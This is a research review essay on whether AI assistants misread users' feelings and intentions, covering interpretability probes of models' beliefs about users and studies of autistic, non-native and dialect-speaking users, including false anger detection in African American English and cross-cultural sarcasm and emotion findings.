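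The model's picture of the user also affected its replies. At first the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when Chen and colleagues shifted its activations towards "low socioeconomic status", it claimed that there were no direct flights. One man who had not mentioned his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model was treating him as a woman.

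In that case the probe correctly identified what the model assumed about the man, but the assumption was wrong. Choi and colleagues, who published through the research organisation Transluce, build their method on this distinction between what a model assumes and what is true. They look for a model's revealed belief, meaning what it appears to assume about the user when it replies. If a model answers a question about renewing a driving licence with directions to an office in Tokyo, it is acting as if the user lives in Japan. They trained decoders for two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Each decoder is a copy of the model that receives the original's activations and answers questions about them in words.

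On real conversations, the decoder for the smaller model identified the user's actual gender 61% of the time, which isn't much better than guessing. In conversations where the model's behaviour consistently pointed to one gender, the decoder identified that gender 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' actual genders. A tool's accuracy about users may therefore be a poor guide to how well it captures the model's view of them, because the model may misread a user or never use the information that the tool finds.

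Asking a model what it thinks of the user works less well than using a decoder. The smaller model gave the correct gender 56% of the time. The larger one was correct 26% of the time when the question was open-ended and 6% when it was multiple-choice, compared with 47% for its decoder. Choi and colleagues suggest that gender is a sensitive topic for models, and that asking may become less reliable as models improve.

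Their models also tended to assume that a user was in the United States, and when asked to write a story about the user, they almost always made the main character female. These strong defaults show how a model with little evidence about a person can rely on general expectations instead.

Most of this does not cover how a user feels at a given moment. Chen and colleagues' four attributes are lasting traits, as are those that Choi and colleagues name, which include religion, occupation and how often someone exercises. In its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic describes a tool that translates the activations of Claude models into text, and its example is also a lasting trait, the user's gender.

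Some studies have looked at passing states. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that the emotion in a text is still detectable in a model's activations hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) later. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, trained probes to detect what a user seems to be seeking, such as validation. But a model can represent the emotion in a message without accurately representing how the writer feels. A probe for frustration might actually detect terseness and still score well if most of the terse people in its test data were frustrated. To rule this out, researchers would have to test it on people who are terse but not frustrated.

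*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) uses a more promising kind of user description, with separate entries for register, such as "terse", and emotional tone, such as "frustrated". These descriptions are meant for simulating users, but an assistant that kept the two separate could note that a user is terse without also marking them as frustrated.

### Can an assistant learn one person's style?

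A capable assistant might stop making this mistake after a few messages, once it has seen how the user writes. Suppose the assistant in the invented example is told that one user in ten is habitually terse, and that frustration comes and goes independently from turn to turn. After one terse message, it should put the chance of frustration at 42%, because it can't yet tell whether the user is habitually terse. If the next two messages are also terse, the chance that the user is frustrated in the latest turn drops to 25% and then 19%. By the third message, the chance that the user is habitually terse is 96%.

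But moods often last longer than one message. If the user is either frustrated or not frustrated for the whole conversation, three terse messages leave the chance of frustration at 43%, about the same as after the first. A lasting bad mood would produce the same messages as a habit of writing tersely. The assistant would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as how the user wrote on other days.

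Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that models can identify some authors from their writing alone. This requires picking up what is distinctive about how a person writes, although recognising an author is different from knowing their mood.

Earlier messages can also change how a model reads a new one. Kumar and colleagues tested requests that could serve good or bad ends, each preceded by five others from the same fictional user. Most of their trained copies inferred bad intentions 26 to 29 percentage points more often after an exploitative history than after a well-meaning one. In the copy trained on text about exploitative users, the history made no difference. Without any history, that copy inferred bad intentions behind 99% of these requests, so a well-meaning history could have lowered the rate substantially. Apparently, a strong expectation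 about users in general can outweigh the evidence about a particular user.

Other results on learning from a person's history are mixed. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024), a GPT model's recommendations were hardly better after 125 of a person's past choices than after 5, though that model is now old. *BED-LLM* (2025) found that a model's beliefs often didn't fit the earlier questions and answers in its context, and added steps to correct this. Filbry and colleagues tested newer models that reason before answering and concluded that these models may no longer need such steps. In a game of twenty questions about animals, one of them stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. But a yes-or-no answer about whether an animal swims is much clearer evidence than the length of a message. Saito and colleagues also found that seeing the user's previous message didn't help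 GPT-5.1 detect dissatisfaction.

Memory that carries over between conversations could show an assistant how someone writes on other days, but the benefit depends on what the memory stores. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models a remembered profile of the user and then a standard test of emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly gets a promotion, and the expected answer is that he most likely feels joy. The questions were about other people, so the user's profile should have made no difference.

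Scores changed significantly for 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% with no user profile, 80% when the user was wealthy and well connected, and 77% when the user faced economic or social barriers. The profiles described people's backgrounds rather than their writing, and the correct answers came from expert consensus, so the study doesn't test whether remembering a user's style would help. But it shows that irrelevant facts about a user can make a model worse at reading emotions. Knowing that a user is usually terse is more relevant to reading a terse message. To find out whether assistants learn a user's style and use that knowledge well, researchers would need to follow people over many conversations and ask them how they felt.

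## Do assistants misread autistic users?

There are good reasons to think assistants misread autistic users, but nobody appears to have compared an assistant's guesses with autistic users' own accounts of what they felt or meant. The closest evidence comes from studies of how well people read autistic people and how models judge invented conversations in which one speaker is direct or literal.

### The double empathy problem

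Psychologists have long explained autistic people's social difficulties as a deficit in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. In *On the ontological status of autism*, Milton (2012) argued that these difficulties arise between people rather than within the autistic person. He used the term "double empathy problem" to describe how people who experience the world very differently struggle to understand each other. Non-autistic people find these misunderstandings strange because they rarely experience them, while autistic people experience them all the time. Milton thought that many autistic people understand non-autistic people better than they are understood in return, perhaps because they have to get by in a mostly non-autistic society.

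He wrote that non-autistic people's guesses about autistic minds are often "wildly inaccurate" and can feel invasive, especially when the guesser ignores the other person's protests. An assistant would repeat this pattern if it told a calm user that it understood their frustration, then kept apologising after they denied being frustrated.

It is less clear whether the theory predicts that assistants will misread autistic users more than others, because a language model is neither autistic nor non-autistic. If it learned what cues mean mainly from non-autistic writers, it should make the same mistakes they do. But its training text probably includes far more writing by autistic people than most non-autistic people ever read, so it could in principle have learned both styles.

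### How well do people read autistic people?

Early experiments mostly supported Milton. Sheppard and colleagues (2016) showed non-autistic observers short, silent videos of people reacting to one of four events, such as a joke or a compliment, and asked them to identify the event. The observers did worse when the person was autistic, even though they found autistic people just as expressive in three of the four situations. Edey and colleagues (2016) had autistic and non-autistic people animate triangles so that one seemed to coax, mock, seduce or surprise another. Non-autistic viewers recognised the intended state more often when the animator was non-autistic, while autistic viewers did equally well with both groups' animations.

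Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) describe both experiments in *Do you feel me?* and ran one that used self-report labels. They filmed two autistic and two non-autistic people talking about emotional events in their lives. The narrators rated how strongly they felt the emotion as they spoke, and 81 members of the public tried to track that intensity from the videos. A score of 1 means an observer's ratings rose and fell exactly with the narrator's.

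Observers averaged .87 for non-autistic narrators and .78 for autistic ones when the narrators were happy, and .91 and .86 when they were sad. The differences for anger, fear and neutral events were not significant, and observers named the emotion equally well for both groups when they chose from six options. The gaps are fairly small, and with only two autistic narrators they may reflect those two people rather than autistic people in general. Even a small tendency to overlook sadness could matter, though, because autistic people have high rates of self-harm and suicidality.

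Other studies measured how much people like autistic people, which is closer to harsh judgement than to misreading. Sasson and colleagues (2017) found that non-autistic people formed worse first impressions of autistic people within seconds of seeing them on video. According to an unsigned web page titled *The double empathy problem*, the difference disappeared when raters read the same conversations as text. This suggests that the worse impressions come more from voices, faces and movements than from words, which would be encouraging for people who type to an assistant. But a transcript of a spoken conversation differs from a message someone typed alone, and the wording of a message can mislead too.

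### Later results are mixed

The theory's best-known experiment, from 2020, had 72 adults pass a story from one person to the next, as in the game Telephone. Chains of autistic people preserved as much of it as chains of non-autistic people, but mixed chains lost details faster. In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, and the mixed chains did no worse than the others. Their analysis found evidence that the type of chain made no difference. The data were 125 times more likely under a model that ignored the type of chain than under one that included it for a factual passage, and about 8 times more likely for a fictional story.

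Crompton and colleagues suggest that differences in age, gender and background in the new, more varied sample may have obscured the effect of autism. The autistic participants were also younger than in the first study and may have done more masking, which means hiding autistic traits to fit in. Neither experiment tested whether participants could guess a feeling. Both measured how much of a story listeners could retell, and a listener can remember every detail without knowing whether the teller was bored.

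*Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism* (2026) tested more directly how well people read minds. The researchers secretly filmed pairs of strangers, one autistic and one not, as they got to know each other and worked out the rules of a game. The strangers then watched the recordings and wrote down what they had been thinking. Another 106 adults, some of them autistic, watched the recordings and tried to guess these thoughts. The autistic viewers were less accurate than the non-autistic ones, even about other autistic people, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Viewers said autistic people were harder to read, but they were not significantly worse at guessing autistic people's thoughts.

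*When We Misread Autistic People* (Steigman, 2026) describes a study led by Yonat Rum at the Hebrew University in which hundreds of people watched autistic and non-autistic adults tell emotional stories from their own lives and rated what the storyteller was feeling from moment to moment. Autistic and non-autistic viewers came equally close to the storytellers' own ratings, though autistic viewers may have been slightly more accurate with autistic storytellers. Non-autistic viewers described themselves as more empathic but were no more accurate, so an observer's apparent warmth may be weak evidence of accuracy.

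Livingston and colleagues (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, argue that the theory is too loosely linked to its predictions, and the predictions to the evidence, and that researchers confuse double empathy with many other things. The studies above illustrate the complaint, since they variously measured memory for a story, liking, and the recognition of emotions. Livingston and colleagues advise against applying the theory in settings such as clinics until the research improves. Bollen and van Grunsven, in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that the theory offers an urgently needed alternative to fallacies and injustices in mainstream autism research. The tests may also be part of the problem. *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising* (2025), which compared the UK and Japan, concluded that common measures of social understanding may not transfer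 well between cultures.

The most disputed part of the theory, that autistic people understand each other especially well, has little bearing on a language model. The more relevant finding is that readers used to the majority style seem to make more mistakes about autistic people for some emotions and situations, usually by a modest amount. That evidence comes from videos and animations, so it can't show how large the gap would be for typed messages.

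### When a cue means something else

One likely source of these mistakes is that a cue can mean something different for autistic people. Eye contact and small signals of attention such as "mm-hm" go with better rapport in pairs of non-autistic people, but the review *Communication in Autistic Adults* reports that using them less predicts better rapport in pairs of autistic people. In the earlier invented example, terseness was only weak evidence of frustration because the user was habitually terse. Here the cue has the opposite meaning, so someone who applied the majority's rule would become more confident in the wrong answer. Directness that strikes many non-autistic people as rude can also be welcome between autistic people.

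A person's style can also change with their surroundings. Miller, Conner and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Mixed-Neurotype Dialogue*, surveyed 154 autistic adults about what helps and hinders their conversations. Loud or unpredictable places could make them lose words, repeat scripted phrases or withdraw. Learning that a particular user is terse may therefore not be enough for an assistant to interpret their messages correctly. A two-word message might be that person's normal style, or it might mean that they are in a crowded station and can barely form a sentence. The survey asked about conversations between people, so it only suggests how autistic users might type to an assistant.

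An assistant also needs suitable words for the feelings it infers. Rutgers' *Getting Autism Right* describes focus groups that Aaron Dallman, an occupational therapy researcher, held with 24 autistic adults aged 18 to 35. Participants overwhelmingly said that standard words such as "happy" and "sad" did not capture what they felt. They often described physical sensations instead, such as giddiness that was like "bees" and anger that began as a boil, tensed the body and ended in headaches. One participant recalled being told how happy they looked when they were "just kind of chilling out".

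If a user says they have bees in their stomach, an assistant could easily infer anxiety. An assistant that had to pick one emotion from a list of six, or even 28, would have no good option for this user even if it understood the message perfectly. The focus groups were small and the participants were all willing to discuss their feelings on a video call, so they may have been unusually good at describing them. Cheang and colleagues note that about half of autistic people also have alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. Some autistic users may therefore find it hard to say what they feel at all, while others can describe it vividly in words that don't match the options on a multiple-choice test.

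### How GPT-4o judged direct and literal speakers

The most relevant study of a language model is *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication* (Haroon, Haroon and colleagues, 2025), from the lead researcher behind NeuroBridge. For the study, GPT-4o wrote 300 two-message dialogues, 100 for each of three kinds of misunderstanding. An autistic member of the research team and two autistic advisers then revised them. The second speaker was always the direct or literal one.

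In the first kind of dialogue, the second speaker misses an implied request. When asked if they checked whether any tickets were left, they say only that they checked. In the second kind, they take a figure of speech literally. When told that a man's words cut like a knife, they ask whether anyone is bleeding. In the third kind, one speaker is thinking of taking up photography, and the other bluntly points out that their painting phase didn't last and tells them not to get their hopes up.

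Haroon and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to act as a communication expert and decide who needed to improve: the first speaker, the second, both or neither. They asked in four ways. The first version gave no further context. The second added that one speaker was autistic, without specifying which. The third told the model to take a "neurodiversity-informed stance", neurodiversity being the idea that differences such as autism are natural variations rather than defects. The fourth included both additions. This produced 1,200 judgements, and the table shows how often GPT-4o's answer was that only the direct or literal speaker should improve.

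| Misunderstanding | No context | Autism mentioned | Neurodiversity mentioned | Both mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed an implied request | 69% | 46% | 37% | 12% |
| Took a figure of speech literally | 76% | 44% | 9% | 1% |
| Spoke bluntly | 77% | 70% | 60% | 53% |

Without context, GPT-4o usually blamed the second speaker for the misunderstanding, and otherwise it nearly always blamed neither. It almost never suggested that the first speaker could be more direct, for example by asking how many tickets are left, or that both speakers could adjust. Milton had criticised the same tendency in psychology to treat a misunderstanding between two people as the fault of one of them.

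These percentages measure harsh judgement. The evidence of misreading is in GPT-4o's explanations, some of which invented intentions for the second speaker. GPT-4o called literal replies "sarcastic", "dismissive" or "purposeful deflection", or said the speaker was "choosing to ignore" the figure of speech. The dialogues were meant to show people who sincerely took the words literally, so these explanations were wrong about what the speakers intended.

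Some favourable verdicts rested on the same mistake. In one dialogue, the first speaker says that a woman has a sharp tongue, and the second asks whether she should be careful not to cut herself. GPT-4o took the question for a "witty" play on words, so it decided that neither speaker needed to improve. It also sometimes criticised a speaker whose misunderstanding it had recognised. The rate at which GPT-4o misread literal speakers could therefore be higher or lower than the 76% in the table. Haroon and colleagues looked for themes in at least a quarter of the explanations but did not count how many contained an invented intention.

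Many people would take the question about the sharp tongue as a joke, as GPT-4o did. Perhaps most people who write such a thing are joking, in which case the model made the best guess it could from two lines of text. But someone who regularly takes figures of speech literally would then keep hearing that they are sarcastic, much as the habitually terse user kept getting apologies.

GPT-4o could object to the blunt replies without misunderstanding anyone, because telling someone not to get their hopes up is discouraging whatever the speaker intended. It accepted a blunt refusal to go to the beach from someone who disliked sand, since the outing concerned both speakers. But it objected when one speaker hoped to learn chess and the other called the game slow and complicated and said that most people lose interest fast. One can disagree with these standards, but they concern tact and don't require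 inferring a mental state.

### What mentioning autism changed

Mentioning autism made GPT-4o less likely to blame the speaker who missed a request or took words literally, but did not significantly change its verdicts on blunt speakers. Its explanations suggest that it often identified the speaker who was meant to be autistic and still recommended that this person change. For example, it described literal interpretation as a difficulty characteristic of autism without suggesting that the other speaker use plainer language. In other cases, it treated the first speaker as possibly autistic and criticised the second for giving an autistic person too little detail or too much discouragement.

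The word "neurodiversity" made a bigger difference than "autism" in all three kinds of dialogue, although the gap was not significant for missed requests. Haroon and colleagues suggest that the two words have different associations in the training text, with "autism" appearing more often in medical writing about impairments and "neurodiversity" in writing that challenges this medical view. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation may also contribute, because an instruction to take a neurodiversity-informed stance strongly suggests that the right answer is "neither". The fall from 76% to 1% may show that GPT-4o followed this hint rather than became better at working out what a literal speaker meant. The result also doesn't show whether users benefit from telling an assistant about their autism, since the model was judging two people other than its user.

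There are other reasons not to generalise far from this study. It tested one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o that newer models have since overtaken. The dialogues were very short, and a model wrote the first drafts. The question asked who needs to improve, which invites criticism. The direct speaker always came second, and no matching dialogues had the second speaker reply in the majority style, so it is unclear how often GPT-4o would have criticised an ordinary reply. Finally, GPT-4o was commenting on conversations it was not part of. An assistant that calls a literal reply sarcastic when asked to assess it might still answer sensibly if a user sent it the same reply.

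Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. The closest newer work is *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026), which measures how models' replies change when their instructions mention neurodivergence. It does not test whether the models understood the user in the first place. Newer models may well do better with the knife and the sharp tongue, since both are easy to recognise as possible literal readings once a model considers them. Improvement on such textbook cases would still leave open whether models misread ordinary messages, which contain no famous idiom to reveal the misunderstanding.

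### Beliefs about autistic people

In the second part of their study, Haroon and colleagues examined how GPT-4o portrays autistic people. The model wrote 50 conversations between partners in conflict about issues such as unfinished chores, then rewrote each one as if one partner were autistic. The autistic characters tended to miss how their partner felt, struggle to express their own feelings, and apologise. GPT-4o described one autistic character's breaking of a laptop as a possible impulsive reaction to overwhelming feelings. When another thanked their partner only briefly, it suggested an "innate difficulty in remembering to verbalize gratitude". It also described autistic characters as logical, practical and good at solving problems, but often treated these traits as a lack of emotional depth.

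The task encouraged stereotypes, because GPT-4o had to change something to make a character autistic. Leaving the conversation unchanged would have been reasonable for many couples but would have looked like a failure to follow the instruction. Even so, the explanations show which differences GPT-4o most readily associated with autism. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) found similar portrayals by having models play autistic characters. Haroon and colleagues also cite an audit of CVs in which models gave lower scores to applicants whose achievements included autism-related awards or memberships. The models had no unusual communication style to misinterpret, so the lower scores suggest bias against autistic people as a group.

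*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) used a simpler test of beliefs about autism. It gave 178 people in Spain 18 myths, such as "Autistic people have no empathy", and 10 true statements, two of which were repeats. Versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini from May 2025 were given the same statements. The reported error rate was 36.2% for the people and averaged 44.8% for the models. The models reportedly did well on technical myths, such as the claim that screen use causes autism, but worse on myths about social and emotional life.

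The headline comparison looks unreliable, however. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel also give the share of people who agreed with each statement, and those shares put the human error rate at about 24%, not the reported 36%. People's average rate of agreement with all the statements, including the true ones, is about 37%. The reported error rates may therefore have counted agreement with true statements as errors, in which case part of the models' apparent disadvantage would come from correct answers. Readers can't redo the comparison because the paper doesn't give the models' answers to each statement.

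The pattern across topics is still plausible. Medical consensus is clear that screens don't cause autism, whereas older writing often describes autistic people as lacking empathy. A model that reproduces the claim about empathy might overlook an autistic user's concern for a friend, or misread a practical suggestion as coldness. But the myth test doesn't show that this happens. A model can reject every myth on the list and still misinterpret a short message, particularly if it has no information that the user is autistic.

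### What autistic users report

Autistic people's own accounts of using assistants are more positive than these experiments might suggest. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 posts about ChatGPT written by self-identified autistic users of Reddit, X and Tumblr between January 2023 and September 2025. Many valued its help with starting and organising tasks, and some found that the way it explained things matched how they thought.

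Some users turned to the assistant when they were overwhelmed. One had typed "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help" and reported that it helped. Though the message was very short, the user had given the feeling, the place and the reason, so the assistant had little to infer. Another user liked not having to mask with an AI, because "It won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly." This user had apparently not received the unnecessary apology that a false alarm can produce, or hadn't minded it.

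Autistic users also asked ChatGPT to explain what confusing messages meant and to soften their own blunt drafts. One person's draft complained that they had contacted a colleague three times and got only a vague answer, while their own users were furious. ChatGPT turned it into a calm request that the colleague take the lead. This works only if the assistant understands what the writer wants the blunt draft to achieve, and here it seems to have understood.

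This help also had drawbacks. One user ended up running every email through ChatGPT and called the result the "ultimate masking", because other people were no longer really dealing with them. An assistant that treats the majority style as the proper one can help people at work and still teach them that their own way of writing is wrong. Users also warned each other that ChatGPT agreed too readily, for example when someone wanted to diagnose themselves.

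Ma and colleagues did not identify feeling misread by the assistant as a theme, but this is weak evidence that it seldom happens. They searched for posts that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism, and a user annoyed by an odd, soothing reply may never write a post connecting it with being autistic. A user who trusts the assistant's interpretation of someone else's message may also have no way to discover that it was wrong. People who gave up on ChatGPT early are probably under-represented too.

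Carik and colleagues (2025) examined discussions in 61 Reddit communities for neurodivergent people, including autistic people and people with ADHD or dyslexia. According to the summary of their work in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, users often found the default replies too neurotypical, meaning too closely fitted to people without such conditions. Many worked around this by telling the model about their preferences and their condition. They were complaining about how the assistant writes, which does not necessarily mean that it misunderstood them.

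In interviews about social difficulties at work, Jang and colleagues found that autistic people were keen to use language models for advice. They liked the models' courteous, clear style, and valued the privacy and constant availability compared with asking colleagues, friends or family. An assistant can therefore be useful to autistic users even if it reads them imperfectly. For some, the realistic alternative is asking a colleague who also misreads them and may remember the misunderstanding.

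### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies compares an assistant's reading of autistic users with what those users say they felt or meant. Haroon and colleagues had autistic people check the dialogues, but the speakers were fictional, so they could not report what they felt or meant. Ma and colleagues studied real users but had no record of what the assistant inferred about them. The studies described earlier that used self-report labels, such as Jin and colleagues' study, did not report separate results for autistic users.

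Existing methods could provide a first estimate. *Fluent but Unfeeling* collected Reddit posts in which people had named their own emotion, hid the emotion word, and had models predict it. The same test could be run on posts from autistic communities and the results compared with those for similar posts from elsewhere. This would cover only people who name their feelings in public, and exact matching would penalise a model for answering "giddy" when the writer had called the same feeling "bees". It would also leave out short messages that mention no feeling, which are the most likely to cause trouble. Studying those requires asking the people who wrote them what they felt.

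## Do assistants misread non-native speakers and dialect speakers?

There is fairly direct evidence that language models wrongly attribute anger to speakers of African American English, although the models tested are now old. Research on people writing in a second language has mostly measured other effects, such as how a model judges the writer or how good an answer the writer gets. There is still reason to expect misreading, because writing in a second language changes many of the cues an assistant relies on.

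### How a second language changes the cues

Native English speakers often soften a request with a phrase such as "I was wondering whether" or "if you have a moment", which learners often leave out. In *Variation in evaluations of the (im)politeness of emails from L2 learners*, Economidou-Kogetsidis (2016) had native English-speaking lecturers and Greek Cypriot students judge the same direct emails from students. In most cases the lecturers found the email more abrupt and less polite than the students did, and felt that the sender hadn't adequately acknowledged how much they were asking for. They also thought less well of the sender's personality.

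Economidou-Kogetsidis and Savvidou (2025), in *Navigating Hierarchies and Culture*, explain that the students did care about politeness but focused on formal address and on words such as "dear", "please" and "thank you". The lecturers cared more about whether the sender recognised the imposition and left them free to refuse. A student who writes "Dear Professor, please send me the notes today" may therefore believe they have been respectful.

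Learners also carry over politeness formulas from their first language. Economidou-Kogetsidis and Savvidou describe research on Chinese students whose thank-you emails to lecturers included promises such as "I will study hard to make you proud of me". The promise makes sense where people see a teacher almost as family, but a reader with English norms might think the writer anxious or desperate to please. Even advanced learners in that research often did not notice when such phrases were out of place. Their good grammar could make a misreading more likely, since it gives the reader no hint that the writer is following different norms.

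A learner with a smaller vocabulary may also choose a word that is too strong, such as "angry", because they don't know "irritated" or "a bit put out". Languages also divide up feelings differently. *CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) points out that Amharic, for example, has no exact word for "surprise". An assistant that read these cues as it would a native speaker's would often be wrong, but none of this shows that assistants do read them that way.

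### How models judge learners' emails

The study of Japanese emails mentioned earlier, *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, is the most careful comparison of how people and models judge second-language writing. Naho Orita, Hayato Ogawa and Daisuke Kawahara used emails in which learners asked for a recommendation letter, asked for a deadline extension or declined a request. The learners' first languages were English, Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish. Native writers had rewritten each email, keeping the content the same.

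Each of 1,536 Japanese raters read one email and rated its writer from 1 to 5 on nine statements. Three concerned fluency, three status (intelligent, competent, educated) and three solidarity (approachable, trustworthy, considerate). In April 2026, six models rated 145 pairs of emails on the same statements. Neither the people nor the models received any information about the writers.

All six models rated learners lower on fluency, status and solidarity. GPT-5.4's gap was 0.95 points for fluency, compared with 1.11 for people, and 0.62 for status, compared with 0.57. Every model understated the solidarity gap, which was 0.49 for people. PLaMo Prime 2.1, a Japanese commercial model, came closest at 0.38, while GPT-5.4's gap was about 0.2.

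The smaller solidarity gap is good news for learners who worry about seeming cold, but raw gaps may understate the effect on them. The models' ratings were closer together than the human ones, so a gap of the same size could move a learner further down a ranking of applicants. The models' explanations would not reveal the problem, because at most 11% of them referred to the writer's competence, even though the ratings showed a clear competence penalty.

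Unlike the human raters, the models also treated learners differently depending on their first language. Orita and colleagues suggest that the models respond to finer details of the text, while people react to the writer as a foreigner. Another possibility is that the models recognised some first languages from the errors and applied a stereotype, but the ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

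All of this is harsh judgement rather than misreading. Only "considerate" comes close to describing a mental state, and the study averages it with the other two solidarity statements.

### False anger in African American English

Much of the research on dialect has looked at stereotypes. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann and colleagues, Nature, 2024) tested models on African American English by adapting the matched-guise technique, in which people hear or read the same content in two language varieties and judge the speaker. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that models from ten institutional and national contexts still associate the dialect with words such as "shady" and "aggressive". It measures the probabilities that models give to such words, so it does not show how they would treat a user.

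A model that associates a dialect with aggression might also find anger in it. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested whether models find anger in African American English, using tweets sent from Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014. They scored each tweet for features of the dialect, such as using "be" for something the writer does regularly ("I be out every Friday"). They then collected emotion labels for 875 tweets, about half of which had many of these features. Only African American speakers of the dialect decided the labels for that half, though they were still judging other people's emotions.

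GPT-4o-mini detected anger where the labels had none 2.8 times as often in the tweets with many dialect features as in the others, and it missed joy four times as often. SpanEmo, an older and widely used emotion detector, had a false alarm rate for anger of 60% on the dialect tweets and 25% on the others. Both rates are high partly because Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present whenever its score reached .05.

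Swearing explains part of the difference. In "some random-ass bar", "-ass" only adds emphasis. Labels from the models and from annotators who didn't speak the dialect depended more on such features than labels from dialect speakers did. The models also generally agreed more with non-speakers than with speakers about joy, anger and disgust, which fits the earlier suggestion that models pick up annotators' mistakes.

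Dorn and colleagues didn't match the tweets for content, and some of the features they used to identify the dialect involve profanity, so the two sets differed in swearing as well as grammar, and perhaps in subject. Only three annotators spoke the dialect, and a single person labelled about a quarter of the dialect tweets. But the errors are consistently towards anger and away from joy, and a detector has to work on the dialect as people write it, including the swearing.

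The problem was also hard to fix with instructions. Dorn and colleagues gave the models examples that outsiders had misunderstood, with explanations by speakers of the dialect, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A version of GPT-4o-mini trained further on community writing and oral histories was only slightly less biased, and it still wrongly detected anger 2.6 times as often in the dialect tweets.

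Across all 2.7 million tweets, SpanEmo also predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (a correlation of .27). Those tweets have no labels to check the predictions against, so we can't tell how much of the correlation is due to error. But a city that used such a detector to map its residents' mood could easily mistake their dialect for anger.

### Sarcasm in Australian, Indian and British English

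Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) compared three national varieties of English in *BESSTIE*. They collected Google reviews and Reddit comments from Australia, India and the UK, and had a native speaker of each variety label them as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not. They then trained nine models on the labelled texts and tested them on new texts from the same variety. The table shows the average macro F1 scores.

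| Task | Australian | Indian | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative, Google reviews | .94 | .64 | .86 |
| Positive or negative, Reddit comments | .78 | .69 | .78 |
| Sarcastic or not, Reddit comments | .62 | .56 | .58 |

The models did worst on Indian English in every row. In Srirag and colleagues' averages, the gap is larger for sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) than for sarcasm, though they say the difference is particularly clear for sarcasm. The small gap for sarcasm may come from the number of sarcastic examples rather than from dialect. Only 13% of the Indian comments were sarcastic, against 42% of the Australian ones, so the models had roughly 220 sarcastic Indian examples to learn from and 740 Australian ones. The British set also had about 220, and its sarcasm score was almost the same as the Indian one.

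Srirag and colleagues trained their best model, Mistral, on each variety and tested it on the other two. Its sentiment scores stayed fairly stable, but training on sarcasm from one country made it worse at recognising sarcasm from the others.

Recognising sarcasm requires knowing what the writer couldn't sincerely mean, which can vary from place to place, whereas "Terrible service" is a complaint in both Sydney and Mumbai. *Nek Minit* (Singh, Srirag and Joshi, 2025) suggests that speakers of Indian English may not see "The sun is out and I am at work yay" as sarcastic. Presumably a sunny day is less of a treat in much of India. Nigerians can also mark sarcasm by switching from Standard English into Pidgin, according to *The Register Gap* (2026). An assistant could understand every word and still not recognise the switch as a sign of sarcasm.

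The more recent *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Before extra training on dialects, the models scored 85% to 87% on BESSTIE's sentiment task but only 34% to 38% on sarcasm. After training for each variety, Qwen3-8B scored about 90% on sentiment in both Indian and Australian English, and did slightly better on Indian than on Australian sarcasm. The other two models still did worse on sentiment in Indian English than in Australian English. The disadvantage for Indian English therefore depends on the model, while sarcasm remains hard for all three. These models are much smaller than those behind the leading assistants, which may do far better.

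Singh and colleagues tried to improve sarcasm detection with better instructions. They gave two open models 150 sarcastic texts each from Australia, India and an American collection. With a plain instruction, the larger model, Gemma3-12B, recognised 97% of the American texts, 70% of the Australian and 59% of the Indian. Naming the country of origin in the instruction raised the Australian and Indian figures by only two percentage points each.

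A five-step instruction worked much better. The model had to work out the situation, separate what the writer believes from what they pretend to believe, propose an explanation of the sarcasm, check it against the context, and revise it. Gemma's accuracy rose to 94% for Australian English and 91% for Indian English. But every text in the test was sarcastic, so a model that called everything sarcastic would have scored 100%. Asking a model to explain the sarcasm may well push it in that direction. Gemma missed less sarcasm with this instruction, but the test doesn't show how often it would misread sincere users as sarcastic.

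The errors also differed between the two countries. In 43 of its 61 failures on Indian texts under the plain instruction, Gemma said that it needed more context. It did so in only 9 of its 45 failures on Australian texts, and in the rest it took the text as sincere. Singh and colleagues counted both as errors, but in a conversation, an assistant that asks what the user meant has not misread the user. When Gemma could search the web, its requests for context on the Indian texts fell from 43 to 4.

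### The same event, a different feeling

An assistant sometimes has to infer a feeling from an event, as when a user writes only that their parents have arranged a marriage for them. Belay and colleagues asked at least five people in each of six countries how they would feel in 400 situations. The choices were joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral. The majority answers often differed between countries. Germany and India had the same majority answer for 29% of the situations, and the closest pairs of countries did for about 55%.

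Most respondents in the United States and the United Arab Emirates said they would be angry about a marriage arranged without their input, while most in Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico chose "neutral". GPT-4 answered "anger" for all six countries, even though the question included where the person lived. It also predicted guilt in every country for someone who hadn't tipped a waiter, although most Germans and Emiratis reported no particular emotion.

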